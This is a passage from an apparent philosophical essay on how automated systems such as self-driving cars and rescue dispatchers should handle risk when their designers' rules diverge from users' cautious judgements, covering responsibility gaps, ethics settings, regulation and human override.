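This argument is convincing only if people are equally likely to be in either accident. If uncertain rescues mostly happen in remote valleys and certain ones in town, the townspeople know in advance that the policy works against them. They also know this if theirs is the only town the centre serves. A designer who relies on equal chances therefore has to check that the same people don't lose every time.

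### Before and after the event

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that a risky policy can be justified to each person by its effect on their prospects beforehand. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. The other vaccine gives each child, independently of the other children, a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

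The second vaccine will almost certainly kill about 1,000 children, far more than the first. But it is plausibly the better choice for each child, and Frick thinks we may choose it for that reason. We could truthfully tell a parent whose child died that we had made the choice in that child's interest too.

A company whose cars lower everyone's risk on the road can give the same answer. Some of the people its cars kill would have lived if humans had been driving, but before the crash the cars had lowered their risk too.

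Sophia Reibetanz had already objected to this kind of reasoning in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argued that if we know a policy will kill somebody, that person has a complaint about a death, and we shouldn't reduce it to a complaint about a small risk just because we don't yet know who they are. On Frick's view, learning who the victims will be can make an acceptable policy unacceptable even though the same number of people die, which gives designers an uncomfortable reason to avoid finding out.

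Reibetanz's objection weakens the case for the lane policy less than it might seem to. Whichever rule the designers pick, some people will die, and each will have an equally serious complaint. Scanlon allows numbers to break a tie between equal complaints, so a rule under which 200 people die is still better than one under which 300 die. The objection matters more when the benefits are small. Driving past parked cars at 17 mph saves each passenger a few seconds and will eventually injure a child, and no passenger's complaint about a delay can match that. Applied strictly, though, this reasoning would rule out nearly all driving, which is a good reason to doubt that we should ignore probability completely when weighing complaints.

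Frick also limits his own view. He would not let a state draw one citizen by lottery for a lethal medical experiment, even if the experiment cured a common disease and the policy raised everyone's life expectancy. When a policy works in stages, he requires each stage to be justifiable to everyone at the time, and nobody could justify the experiment to the person drawn.

This requirement seems to count against the neutral rescue centre. Its policy might improve every citizen's chances in advance, but at each call it passes over someone it could certainly save. A defender could answer that failing to rescue a person isn't like experimenting on them, and that the three people at Accident 2 need help too. I expect the second point won't convince many contractualists, since they don't add the three people's claims together.

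### Are case judgements evidence or bias?

Designers might hope to avoid these arguments by showing that the case-by-case judgements are mistaken. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people are too cautious because they treat each risky choice as unique rather than as one of many. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999) that people became more willing to accept a series of bets once they saw the full range of possible totals. If a person drops an objection after seeing the totals, they probably objected because they hadn't pictured them.

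The psychologist Joshua Greene makes a broader argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, which work well for problems that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared us for. The manual mode is deliberate reasoning. Nobody has much experience of setting a rule for 100,000 cars, so on Greene's view we should put little trust in our reactions to such a rule and reason it through instead.

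Selim Berker replied to an earlier version of this argument in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). He argued that facts about how a judgement arises can't discredit it unless we also decide which features of a case matter morally, and that decision rests on another intuition. For example, calling caution about the rescue a bias assumes that only the expected number of survivors matters, which the cautious coordinator denies.

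Case judgements can also respond to something real that the calculation leaves out. A driver who distrusts a 0.1% estimate may be right to, especially if every car in the fleet makes the same estimate. Someone who objects to passing close to a cyclist may have noticed who bears the risk. Both people may struggle to explain their reactions, but a designer who dismissed those reactions would lose a useful warning.

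This suggests treating people's judgements about cases as evidence while checking what they are responding to. The preference for staying in lane is weaker evidence than it first appears, because justifying it requires giving rare disasters so much weight, and because many people may simply dislike swerving. The preference for the certain rescue is stronger evidence, since it fits both ordinary caution and a plausible view about individual claims, although it changes with the wording, which counts against it.

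### The designers are human too

An endorsed divergence is a conflict between two human judgements about different questions, though it is easy to describe as a machine overruling human judgement. The designers who chose the rule may have thought about it for months with better information than any driver has, so their judgement about the policy can also be a considered one.

The designers' judgement needs checking in the same way. A car company isn't a disinterested judge, because it earns more if its cars wait less. A regulator with nothing to gain from the fleet's profits would be a better one. Rawls's conditions also require more than calculating the expected deaths. The designers would have to look at the 200 deaths and the 300, picture some of the individual encounters, and still find the rule acceptable.

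When both judgements pass these tests, a person who holds both can reasonably decide which to revise by comparing what would be lost by keeping each. A coordinator who insists on certain rescues saves, on average, 50 fewer lives per 100 calls when the other team has a 50% chance of success, but only two fewer when it has a 34% chance. Asking people to give up a case judgement is reasonable when doing so would save 50 lives. When it would save only two, and the gamble does worse almost half the time and always leaves behind someone the team could have saved, the designers could just as reasonably give up their own judgement instead.

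## What is lost when such choices are accepted?

Suppose the designers of the self-driving car have good evidence for their rule and keep it. The car changes lanes, its cautious owner puts up with this, and over many encounters fewer people die. Philosophers have still found drawbacks to living with such a machine, from the owner's distress after a crash to a slow decline in people's judgement.

Some of these losses would come with any automation. We can identify them by imagining a matching car, which always does what its owner would do after careful thought. If the matching car leads to the same loss, divergence from the owner's judgement isn't the cause, and designers can't prevent the loss by making the car more cautious.

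### Being close to a harm one would not have chosen

A woman is in her car when it changes lanes and causes a crash that kills two people. She would have stayed in lane. Thoma lists several ways users are closer to such harms than designers are. Users decide to use the machine, they often see what happens and have to live with the memory, and sometimes their own lives are at risk. The manufacturer may also have told them to monitor the machine. The woman may therefore feel responsible for a choice she didn't control, which Thoma considers a serious burden.

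Part of the burden comes with any fatal crash. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought a careful driver who kills a child he couldn't have seen will feel terrible, even though he has nothing to reproach himself for. The owner of a matching car would probably feel much the same. But she could at least tell herself she would have made the same choice, whereas the owner of the neutral car believes the choice was wrong.

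One reply is that somebody carries a burden whichever way the car is built. Designers who give cautious owners the car they want have to disregard the extra deaths they expect as a result, and Thoma thinks this may be about as hard for them as having a risk-neutral car is for its owner. That seems right about the designers' consciences, but they won't be at the scene of an accident as the owner would.

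The burden also depends on what the owner thought she was buying. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two models of an AI agent. On the proxy model, it represents its user and should share the user's attitude to risk. On the off-the-shelf tool model, it is a product for getting good results, and its developers set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. Few people expect a lift to share their attitude to risk. Similarly, a buyer who knows that her car is a tool in this sense may still dislike what it does, but she has less reason to feel betrayed.

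### Who answers for the harm?

Philosophers say there is a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the idea to Andreas Matthias. People normally blame a machine's designer or owner for its errors because that person controls how it works. Matthias thought this stops making sense once a machine learns to do things nobody programmed. Society must then either put up with harms for which nobody is responsible or do without the machines.

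Danaher describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that divided the problem into five gaps:

- **Accountability:** nobody can explain the harm to the public.
- **Culpability:** nobody deserves the blame.
- **Compensation:** nobody pays the victims.
- **Obligation:** nobody has a duty to make the machine avoid harm.
- **Virtue:** nobody tries to develop a habit of taking responsibility for what machines do.

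An endorsed divergence should leave a smaller responsibility gap than a malfunction, because the designers foresaw it. An article on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog similarly argues that people who knowingly deploy an autonomous weapon that will commit war crimes are responsible for those crimes, so there is no gap. A gap is most plausible when they didn't know. The manufacturer of the lane-changing car knows roughly how many people its rule will kill, so it can explain the rule, defend it and pay compensation.

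It is harder to find someone it would be fair to hold responsible. The owner can object, as Thoma does on her behalf, that the choice makes sense only for a whole fleet. A critic could answer that she bought the car and could have found out how it would behave. Thoma accepts that users make the final decision to deploy a machine, but thinks it is natural for them to resist responsibility. Their resistance is easier to justify if every car on the market has the same rule, since the owner's only alternative is then to go without a car.

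Designers could also be blamed unfairly if customers insist on cautious cars and more people die. The designers knew the total number of deaths in advance, so on the Oxford argument they are responsible for it, but they could fairly say that they were only carrying out their customers' wishes. The customers never asked for that total, since each was thinking about one car. It may then be hard to find anyone who should answer for the extra deaths, even though every car did what its owner would have wanted. So matching machines to human judgement doesn't guarantee that somebody is responsible for the results.

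### The unlucky owner

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask whether the law could still hold owners responsible. One option is to require owners to watch the road and take over in an emergency. This would be fair only if they had a real chance of preventing the crash. German figures cited in the paper show about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch for about 97 years, on average, to meet one, and longer in a safer car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that many people could stay alert for so rare an event. If they can't, it is a form of defamation for the state to publicly blame an owner for a death she couldn't have prevented.

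A duty to intervene makes even less sense when the designers endorse the divergence. The duty exists so that a person can correct the machine's errors, but the designers don't regard changing lanes as an error. If the owner takes the wheel to stay in lane, she undoes the policy.

The other option is to drop the duty and hold owners responsible only for taking the risk of using a car. Suppose that 100,000 owners each meet the lane case once and all their cars change lanes. About 99,900 owners get home without a crash, and about 100 are in crashes that each kill two people. They all took the same risk, so it seems unfair to blame only the 100.

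Nagel would disagree if the owners had done something wrong. On his view, luck matters once a driver is at fault, so a careless driver who kills a child deserves far more blame than an equally careless driver who meets nobody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that fault comes in degrees and that no driver is entirely without it, because anyone who uses a car knows it puts other people at some risk. They think it would be absurd if luck made no difference to a blameless driver but a huge difference to one who was very slightly to blame. They conclude that all users should share the responsibility, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

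In an invented example, ten million people own these cars, which change lanes in 100,000 such encounters a year. Each death costs £2 million in compensation. Each owner then pays £40 a year, but would pay £60 if the cars always stayed in lane.

Paying victims from a fund closes the compensation gap but may leave a gap in blame. A family that wants someone to admit to a terrible choice will receive only money. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect this to an older philosophical dispute over reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Little is lost if responsibility is mostly about paying for harm and preventing more of it, but the loss is real if victims are owed a person whom they can properly resent.

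Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would also limit manufacturers' liability if that liability held back safer cars. They would not limit it for a company that sells a car with a major known defect because repairs cost too much, and they give the Ford Pinto as an example. The lane-changing rule differs from the Pinto case because the alternative to the rule kills more people. A company whose cars drive faster past parked cars to save time is harder to excuse because it accepts injuries in exchange for convenience.

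The argument from luck applies to every kind of automated car, including one that does what its owner would have done. But that owner at least can't complain that she is bearing the consequences of a choice she rejects.

### Should some gaps stay open?

Danaher thinks that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when we face a tragic choice, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients faces such a choice. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicting desires than conflicting beliefs. If you believe you married on a Friday and then learn it was a Saturday, the false belief disappears. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and you choose Aruba, you may go on wishing you had seen New York. In the same way, the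 doctor will still feel that she failed the patient she didn't save.

People cope with such choices by denying that they are tragic, by accepting responsibility for them or by handing them to someone else. Handing over a choice often moves the distress to another person, as when social media companies employ moderators to look at traumatic posts so that users don't have to. Present-day machines don't seem to suffer, so delegating to them causes less distress, but only if people don't then insist on tracing the responsibility back to a human.

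If Danaher is right, part of the burden on users comes from a mistake about who should feel responsible. A rescue coordinator who had to leave somebody to die might be glad that the system made the choice. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he accepts that people need to make enough decisions themselves to remain capable moral agents.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't reduce responsibility, so hospital managers who let a machine divide up the budget are as responsible for the result as if they had done it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless, and that it is often unfair to blame anybody for a tragic choice. He is more concerned that companies will use machines to hide their part in a harm, as critics accused Facebook of doing when its advertising algorithm facilitated antisemitic adverts.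 He proposes requiring open discussion before anyone delegates a choice, and compensating victims from insurance funds.

The argument works better for the coordinator than for the designers of an endorsed divergence, who made the choice themselves when they set the rule. Danaher accepts that programming can force people to spell out such trade-offs, but he points out that designers could also keep them vague. In a public rescue service, that would spare the designers but make it harder for families to find out why no help came. Many disputed choices aren't tragic in his sense anyway. When a car slows down past a school to protect children, its passenger loses a few seconds, which hardly leaves a moral obligation unmet.

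### Control moves to companies and governments

Thoma expects the high-level framing to greatly change who controls moral choices. A state can tell human drivers what to do in a dangerous moment, but it often has to excuse those who do something else, because they have little time to think. Drivers would also resent such close supervision. A manufacturer, however, can change how all its cars behave with a software update, and a regulator can order it to do so.

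Moral mistakes spread more easily when one designer decides for everyone. If 1,000 rescue coordinators decide for themselves, some will send the team to Accident 1 and others to Accident 2, and they can compare results and argue about them. If one designer decides for all 1,000 centres and gets the balance wrong, every centre makes the same mistake, and there are no different choices to compare it with. Whoever is in control may also have their own interests. When Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school times, the company could refuse, and it stood to lose money by agreeing.

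Central control can also make mistakes easier to find and correct. When doctors at regional hospitals chose who received each liver, it would have been hard to show that their separate decisions put younger patients at a disadvantage. The national score put the weights in one place, where charities could examine them and press for changes. In 2023, California's regulator took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the state's public roads at once by suspending the company's permits. It could not have done that with thousands of careless human drivers. But the public gets this benefit only if it can find out what the rule is. A company that keeps its weights secret controls the choices while giving outsiders little chance to correct them.

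A company that made cars whose choices matched human judgement would have the same power, since it could change the cars whenever it liked. Automation creates this power, and endorsed divergence is one way of using it. Thoma worries that those in control would make choices that differ from the ones people would have made for themselves.

### Fewer reasonable ways to choose

If careful people can reasonably disagree about how cautious to be, a fixed rule takes away options that some of them could defend. This matters to anyone who believes in liberal neutrality. Governments and companies can sometimes stay neutral without leaving a decision to individuals, by finding a principle that everyone could accept from their own point of view. Such a principle is hard to find in the lane case, because a cautious owner gains nothing from a risk-neutral rule. Thoma therefore regards neutrality as a promising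 argument for letting individuals decide.

Uniformity causes this loss, whichever choice the machine makes. A fleet that always stayed in lane would take the same freedom away from owners who wanted to change lanes. Cars that each followed their own owner's choice would preserve the full range of choices.

The best reply is that this freedom lets drivers decide how much risk other people bear. A stranger at the roadside faces a 0.3% chance of death or none, depending on who is driving, and has no reason to value that variety. States don't let people choose their own speed limits, and for the same reason they could refuse to let drivers choose how much risk to impose on strangers. Adjustable settings would give owners back some choice, but would give none to the people outside the car.

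Still, states leave many choices about other people's safety to doctors, drivers and rescue coordinators. If they do this only because nobody could write and enforce a rule for every situation, machines remove that reason, and not much is lost. If they also do it out of respect for people's judgement, a fixed rule takes away something valuable. The claim to neutrality is stronger for the nursebot, because the patient bears most of the risk. One patient might want a nurse for every odd symptom, while another would rather sleep, and it is hard to see why the designers should decide this for both.

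### A policy instead of a reason

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with letting an autonomous weapon decide whom to kill, however well it chooses. One of their objections, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, assumes that programmers would have to reproduce human moral judgement in the machine, and holds that they can't because no set of rules captures it.

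Better technology might weaken that objection, but not their other one, that a machine doesn't act for moral reasons. They compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't see other people's suffering as a reason to hold back. Most people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers to war, even if it killed no one it shouldn't. The three philosophers treat this as a strong reason against such weapons, though a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh it.

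Other philosophers have challenged the argument. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers don't always act for good reasons. A weapon that can't act for bad reasons may therefore be preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also rejects the claim that weapons that choose as well as people do would still be impermissible.

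Machines might also come to respond to reasons in a limited way. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that a useful military robot would have to understand when people blame it and respond appropriately, since it is bound to make mistakes. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, mention the common worry that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need for moral decisions. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but argues that many such systems still wouldn't be responsible for what they did because they would rely on moral deference, taking moral verdicts from someone else.

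This matters in practice to the families of the two passengers who die after the car changes lanes. They could ask a human driver what she saw and why she moved over, and she could explain, apologise or admit that she was wrong. The manufacturer can tell them that cars which change lanes in this situation kill a third fewer people. That is true and important, but the manufacturer would tell the family of anyone killed under the rule the same thing.

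Human institutions often give such answers too. A hospital that follows a triage protocol can only tell a family that the protocol saves more patients. But a doctor can notice that the protocol wasn't written for a patient like this one, and make an exception. A machine can do this only if its design or training has prepared it for such a case.

The matching car doesn't act for moral reasons either, so this loss comes mainly from automation. Its owner could still stand by the choice and give the families her own reasons for it. The cautious owner of the neutral car can't honestly do that, so the families would have to go to the designers, who can defend the rule but may never have considered a crash like this one.

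### Leaving judgement to the machine

People may come to rely on machines for moral judgements as they do for directions. In *Technological Moral Luck*, Kühler observes that many drivers follow their navigation systems "blindly", and that people may feel less responsible for a result because they weren't in control.

Deference is often sensible. A self-driving car can probably measure the speed of approaching traffic better than its owner can, so she should usually trust its estimate of the risk. But measurements can't determine how cautious the car should be. Its designers decided that, and when the car changes lanes, she may not notice that its choice depends on their moral decision as well as on a measurement. After a few years she may believe that changing lanes is right because cars always do it.

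If enough people change their minds this way, society loses a check on its machines. Complaints would stop, and the designers might take the silence as proof that they were right. A new system trained on people's ratings would learn judgements that people had picked up from the old one.

People can also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning how many lives the rule saves. One could test for this by altering the case. If the chance of a fatal crash with the car behind rose to 0.2%, an owner who had understood the argument would want the car to stay in lane, while one who had only got used to the manoeuvre might not see why the higher risk mattered.

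Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose practical skills when they rely on AI, though it doesn't concern moral choices. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. The 19 doctors were all experienced.

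Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is worrying because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. AI might help beginners learn what to look for and make experienced doctors less watchful. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, still describes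 evidence on long-term effects as scarce.

The Polish study measured skill at finding growths, not moral judgement. Finding growths is somewhat like noticing that a patient is frightened or that a cyclist has no room, so a nurse who leaves such noticing to a robot might get worse at it. Any decline in her moral judgement would be harder to detect, though, because a laboratory can check whether a growth is an adenoma but no test can show whether she weighed a patient's interests properly.

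Divergence doesn't cause this loss, since the doctors and the software in Poland had the same aim. It might even slow the loss. A nurse who often disagrees with a robot has to keep thinking about why, but she could easily stop paying attention if it always did what she would have done.

### Which costs remain when the machine's choice is better?

Suppose the cautious owner studies the figures, hears the arguments on both sides, and decides that her car was right to change lanes. The harms that came from disagreeing with it then largely end. She may still be haunted by the crash, but no longer by the thought that the car made the wrong choice, and she can give the families a reason that she believes.

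The better choice does little to reduce the other losses. It is still unfair to blame her and not the 99,900 luckier owners, unless they share the responsibility. The company still controls every car, and its next update could replace a good rule with a bad one. Other careful owners can't choose differently. The car doesn't act for moral reasons, and its owner gets little practice in making such choices.

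These losses would seem small to most people compared with the 100 lives the rule saves in 100,000 encounters. They matter more when the gain is small, as in the rescue with a 34% chance of success, where the neutral policy saves on average only one more person in 50 calls. A town could reasonably decide that this gain wasn't worth giving up its coordinators' right to choose.

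## Can the gap be narrowed, and at what price?

A town could restore human judgement to its rescue service by putting its coordinators back in charge, but it would lose whatever the automated system did better. Most proposed remedies keep the system and change who sets its rules, how cautious it is or who can overrule it.

### Giving owners a dial

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a self-driving car with a dial that sets whom the car protects in a crash where somebody is bound to die. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In impartial mode, it saves the greater number, whoever they are. In egoistic mode, it puts its passengers first. An owner could change the setting for a single trip, for example when a child is on board.

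Part of the argument for the dial is legal. A driver who did not create the danger, and who can save her own life only by hitting pedestrians, can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, so the plea is much weaker, especially if the program kills several people to save one. If the passenger sets the dial, the person whose life is at stake again makes the choice. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurance would presumably cost more in egoistic mode.

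A finer dial would let her set how much weight the car gives to each life. At 0.6, her life has a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's has a weight of 0.4. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing her, and driving straight on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for her with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the pedestrian, and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is only 70%, the pedestrian's figure falls to 0.28 and the car drives straight on. With equal weights, it would have swerved in both cases.

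This dial changes whose life counts for more, but the car still compares expected harms, so it remains risk neutral. The dial would not help the cautious owner in the lane case, because she is safe whichever way the car goes, and Contissa and colleagues think the car should then minimise deaths. She would need a separate setting for caution. Thoma also concludes that if machines act for their users, and reasonable people disagree about risk, the machines should have adjustable risk settings as well as ethics settings.

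A risk setting would give the owner back a choice that she could defend to a victim's family. It would also make her answerable for that choice, which some owners would rather avoid.

### When everyone chooses the selfish setting

In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected that personal ethics settings would make everyone less safe. Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. Three people are travelling in two cars, each equally likely to be in any seat, and everyone in one of the cars must die. One person dies if every car has to save the greater number, but the expected number of deaths rises to 1.5 if every car protects its own passengers.

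With one more assumption, we can work out what each owner has to gain. Suppose that chance decides which car controls the outcome, perhaps because only one of them still has room to steer. An owner's chance of dying is then:

| Owner's setting | Other cars save the greater number | Other cars protect their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 33% | 67% |
| Protect own passengers | 17% | 50% |

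For example, an owner with the selfish setting among altruists dies only if she is alone in her car (one chance in three) and the other car has control (one in two). Whatever the others do, the selfish setting cuts her risk by about 17 percentage points, so a self-interested owner will choose it. When everybody does, each person's risk is 50%, though it would have been 33% if they had all chosen the altruistic setting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller propose that the government require every car to minimise harm to all the people affected.

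Some evidence suggests that owners would be selfish. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves. In surveys that Contissa and colleagues cite, people were comfortable with cars that minimised deaths but wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and most disapproved of a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. If such a law discouraged people from using driverless cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented, because these dilemmas are rare and ordinary crashes are common.

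The objection doesn't apply to Thoma's cases because they are independent of each other. A cautious setting in the lane case doesn't protect the owner by making anyone else worse off, or change the choices that other cars face. A regulator who imposed neutrality would therefore be overruling cautious owners, not stopping them from making each other worse off.

The regulator could still point out to owners that they also walk beside roads and ride in other people's cars. If all owners are equally likely to be victims, 100,000 encounters will kill 300 of them under cautious settings and 200 under neutral ones. An owner who thought only about her own survival would be indifferent to her own car's setting but would want everyone else's to be neutral.

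### Copying a person's caution

Designers could try to find out how cautious each user is and build a machine to match, instead of giving people a dial to set its caution themselves. This is the proxy model of Clatterbuck and colleagues. Under their tool model, users would choose among a few products with known results.

Many designs fall between these two. A system can copy its user's attitudes unless they are extreme. Or it can start neutral and move partway towards the user's level of caution. Developers can also vary caution by task, so that an assistant takes more risks with restaurant bookings than with savings.

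Financial advisers already offer something like the tool model. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 in the conservative one would have grown to about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. The same sum in the aggressive one would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. A customer can see how much growth they would give up for smaller losses and decide whether it is worth it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar records for AI travel assistants, such as how many flights each version misses and how long its users wait in airports.

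A car showroom could display the same kind of label, listing 200 deaths per 100,000 lane encounters for the neutral model and 300 for the cautious one. But cautious investors bear the losses from their own caution, whereas a cautious driver's choice would harm other people. Offering a menu of labelled models would let the user make an informed choice but would do nothing for bystanders.

The proxy model depends on measuring people's attitudes to risk, which is hard to do well. Researchers can ask people how cautious they are, watch what they do, or offer them lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that different methods give inconsistent results, and that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones.

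Small errors could matter a lot. In Holt and Laury's experiment, people made ten choices between a lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize in each lottery, p, rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. If Buchak's formula raises p to the power k, someone who takes the safer lottery five times has a k between about 1.16 and 1.57, and someone who takes it six times has a k between about 1.57 and 2.25.

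Preferring one certain rescue to a 50% chance of saving three people requires a k of just under 1.6. A rescue centre set to match the first person would therefore gamble, while one set to match the second almost certainly would not. One answer about a couple of dollars could decide whether the centre saves an average of 150 people per 100 calls or exactly 100. A person's caution about two dollars is also a doubtful guide to their caution with lives.

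Even with a perfect measurement, designers would still have to decide which kind of caution to copy. An investor may want each investment to be safe and also want a comfortable retirement, but safe investments make a comfortable retirement less likely. Caution about one thing can also produce recklessness about another. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who is very anxious about being late, and whose car calculates that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time.

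### Choosing for strangers

Designers who don't know people's attitudes could follow Buchak's rule and use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She extends the rule to groups, so someone choosing for several people should defer to the most cautious reasonable member. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote her example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts don't work. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and make everyone late.

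The number of lives lost depends on who counts as "reasonable". Suppose the most extreme person who still counts squares the probability of the better outcome. Over 100 calls, a rescue centre that followed this person would save 50 fewer people on average when the gamble had a 50% chance of success, and two fewer when it had a 34% chance. In the lane case, the rule would cause no extra deaths, since this person changes lanes too. If drivers who stay in lane also counted as reasonable, the rule would cause 100 extra deaths per 100,000 encounters.

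Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying them a chance of something better. A client whose adviser is too timid also has a complaint, because they may end up poorer than they would have liked. Buchak says this difference is part of ordinary morality, but Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this view already assumes a good deal of caution.

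Their objection is particularly strong in the rescue case, where people will die if the cautious rule denies them a chance. The carpool example is much easier because being careful only causes delay. The nursebot case is closer to the carpool on a quiet night, when a needless call takes ten minutes of a nurse's time. The rule seems good then, but it is harder to defend when the nurse would have to leave another patient.

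### Rules made in public

A government can settle the question for everyone. This takes the choice away from the owner, but the public can at least see the rule and vote against the people who made it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make the roads safer. In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no car will have to pass the full test before 2027.

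The comparison with a careful driver tests how safe the cars are, so they could pass without making each choice as that driver would. A car that changes lanes, for example, kills fewer people than a careful driver who stays, so it would do better on the test. The test is still demanding. Waymo's published crash figures don't show that its cars would pass, because they compare the cars with ordinary drivers, including drunk and tired ones.

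A stricter test would be whether a careful and competent driver might have made the particular manoeuvre. British courts already judge people accused of careless driving in roughly this way. A car that drove past a stopped school bus would fail, while one that changed lanes would probably pass, since some careful drivers would do the same. The test is good at catching malfunctions, but it would allow most of the choices that careful people disagree about.

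Germany began with principles from an ethics commission appointed by the transport minister. In 2017 the commission concluded, as Bracanović quotes it, that "human lives must not be 'offset' against each other", and that cars may not sacrifice one person to save several. But it also accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could be justifiable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. This resembles Frick's view that we can justify a risky policy to each person by its effect on their prospects. The commission's principles probably permit the lane-changing rule, although the two passengers behind could complain that the car had offset their lives against another.

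The commission's report helped shape Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving. The law puts human life ahead of property and forbids cars from choosing between people based on personal characteristics such as age, but it leaves open how much the number of people at risk should count. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, calls the law's treatment of moral dilemmas "(non-)regulation".

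Bracanović would give cars no ethics settings, by which he means no programmed rules for choosing one life over another. He argues that a selfish setting lets owners use other people merely as a means to their own survival, and that a mandatory setting lets the state do the same. He also thinks utilitarians should worry about the side effects of a mandatory setting. He compares such a setting to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random to be killed for their organs. The lottery would save lives, but everyone would live in fear of being picked.

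The comparison seems strained for the lane case, in which changing lanes exposes each passenger to a 0.1% risk to spare someone else a 0.3% risk. A car without ethics settings will also either stay in its lane or change, depending on how engineers have programmed its ordinary driving. Either default will kill some number of people, and without an explicit moral rule nobody has to defend that number.

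A government could also start from public opinion, though Bracanović points out that a majority can be wrong, however large it is. Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*, propose a way to use public opinion without simply obeying it. Policymakers would treat survey results, such as those of the Moral Machine, as one input and look for a policy that fits both the results and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes would count for more where reasonable people disagree and for less where there is an ethical consensus.

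This could lead to different answers in Thoma's two main cases. Suppose surveys found that most people wanted the car to stay in its lane and the rescue team to choose the certain rescue. In the lane case, two very different principles, minimising expected deaths and comparing each person's complaint separately, both favour changing lanes. In the rescue case, comparing complaints favours the certain rescue, as does an ordinary degree of caution. Policymakers would therefore have much better reason to follow the public on the rescue, particularly in the 34% version, where doing so raises expected deaths only slightly.

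The method is slower and less certain. Somebody also has to choose which principles to consider and decide when the fit is good enough, and two honest committees could choose differently.

### Letting a person overrule the machine

Another option is to keep the neutral rule and let a person override it. This can work only if the person has time to step in. A nurse can look in on a patient the robot has stayed silent about, if something prompts her to, but a passenger can't usefully review a lane change that takes two seconds.

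The Uber crash in Tempe shows how little a human supervisor may be able to do. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the safety driver had completed the route more than 70 times, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't alert her. It then kept reclassifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from the object and travelling at 39 mph. She also believed an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it.

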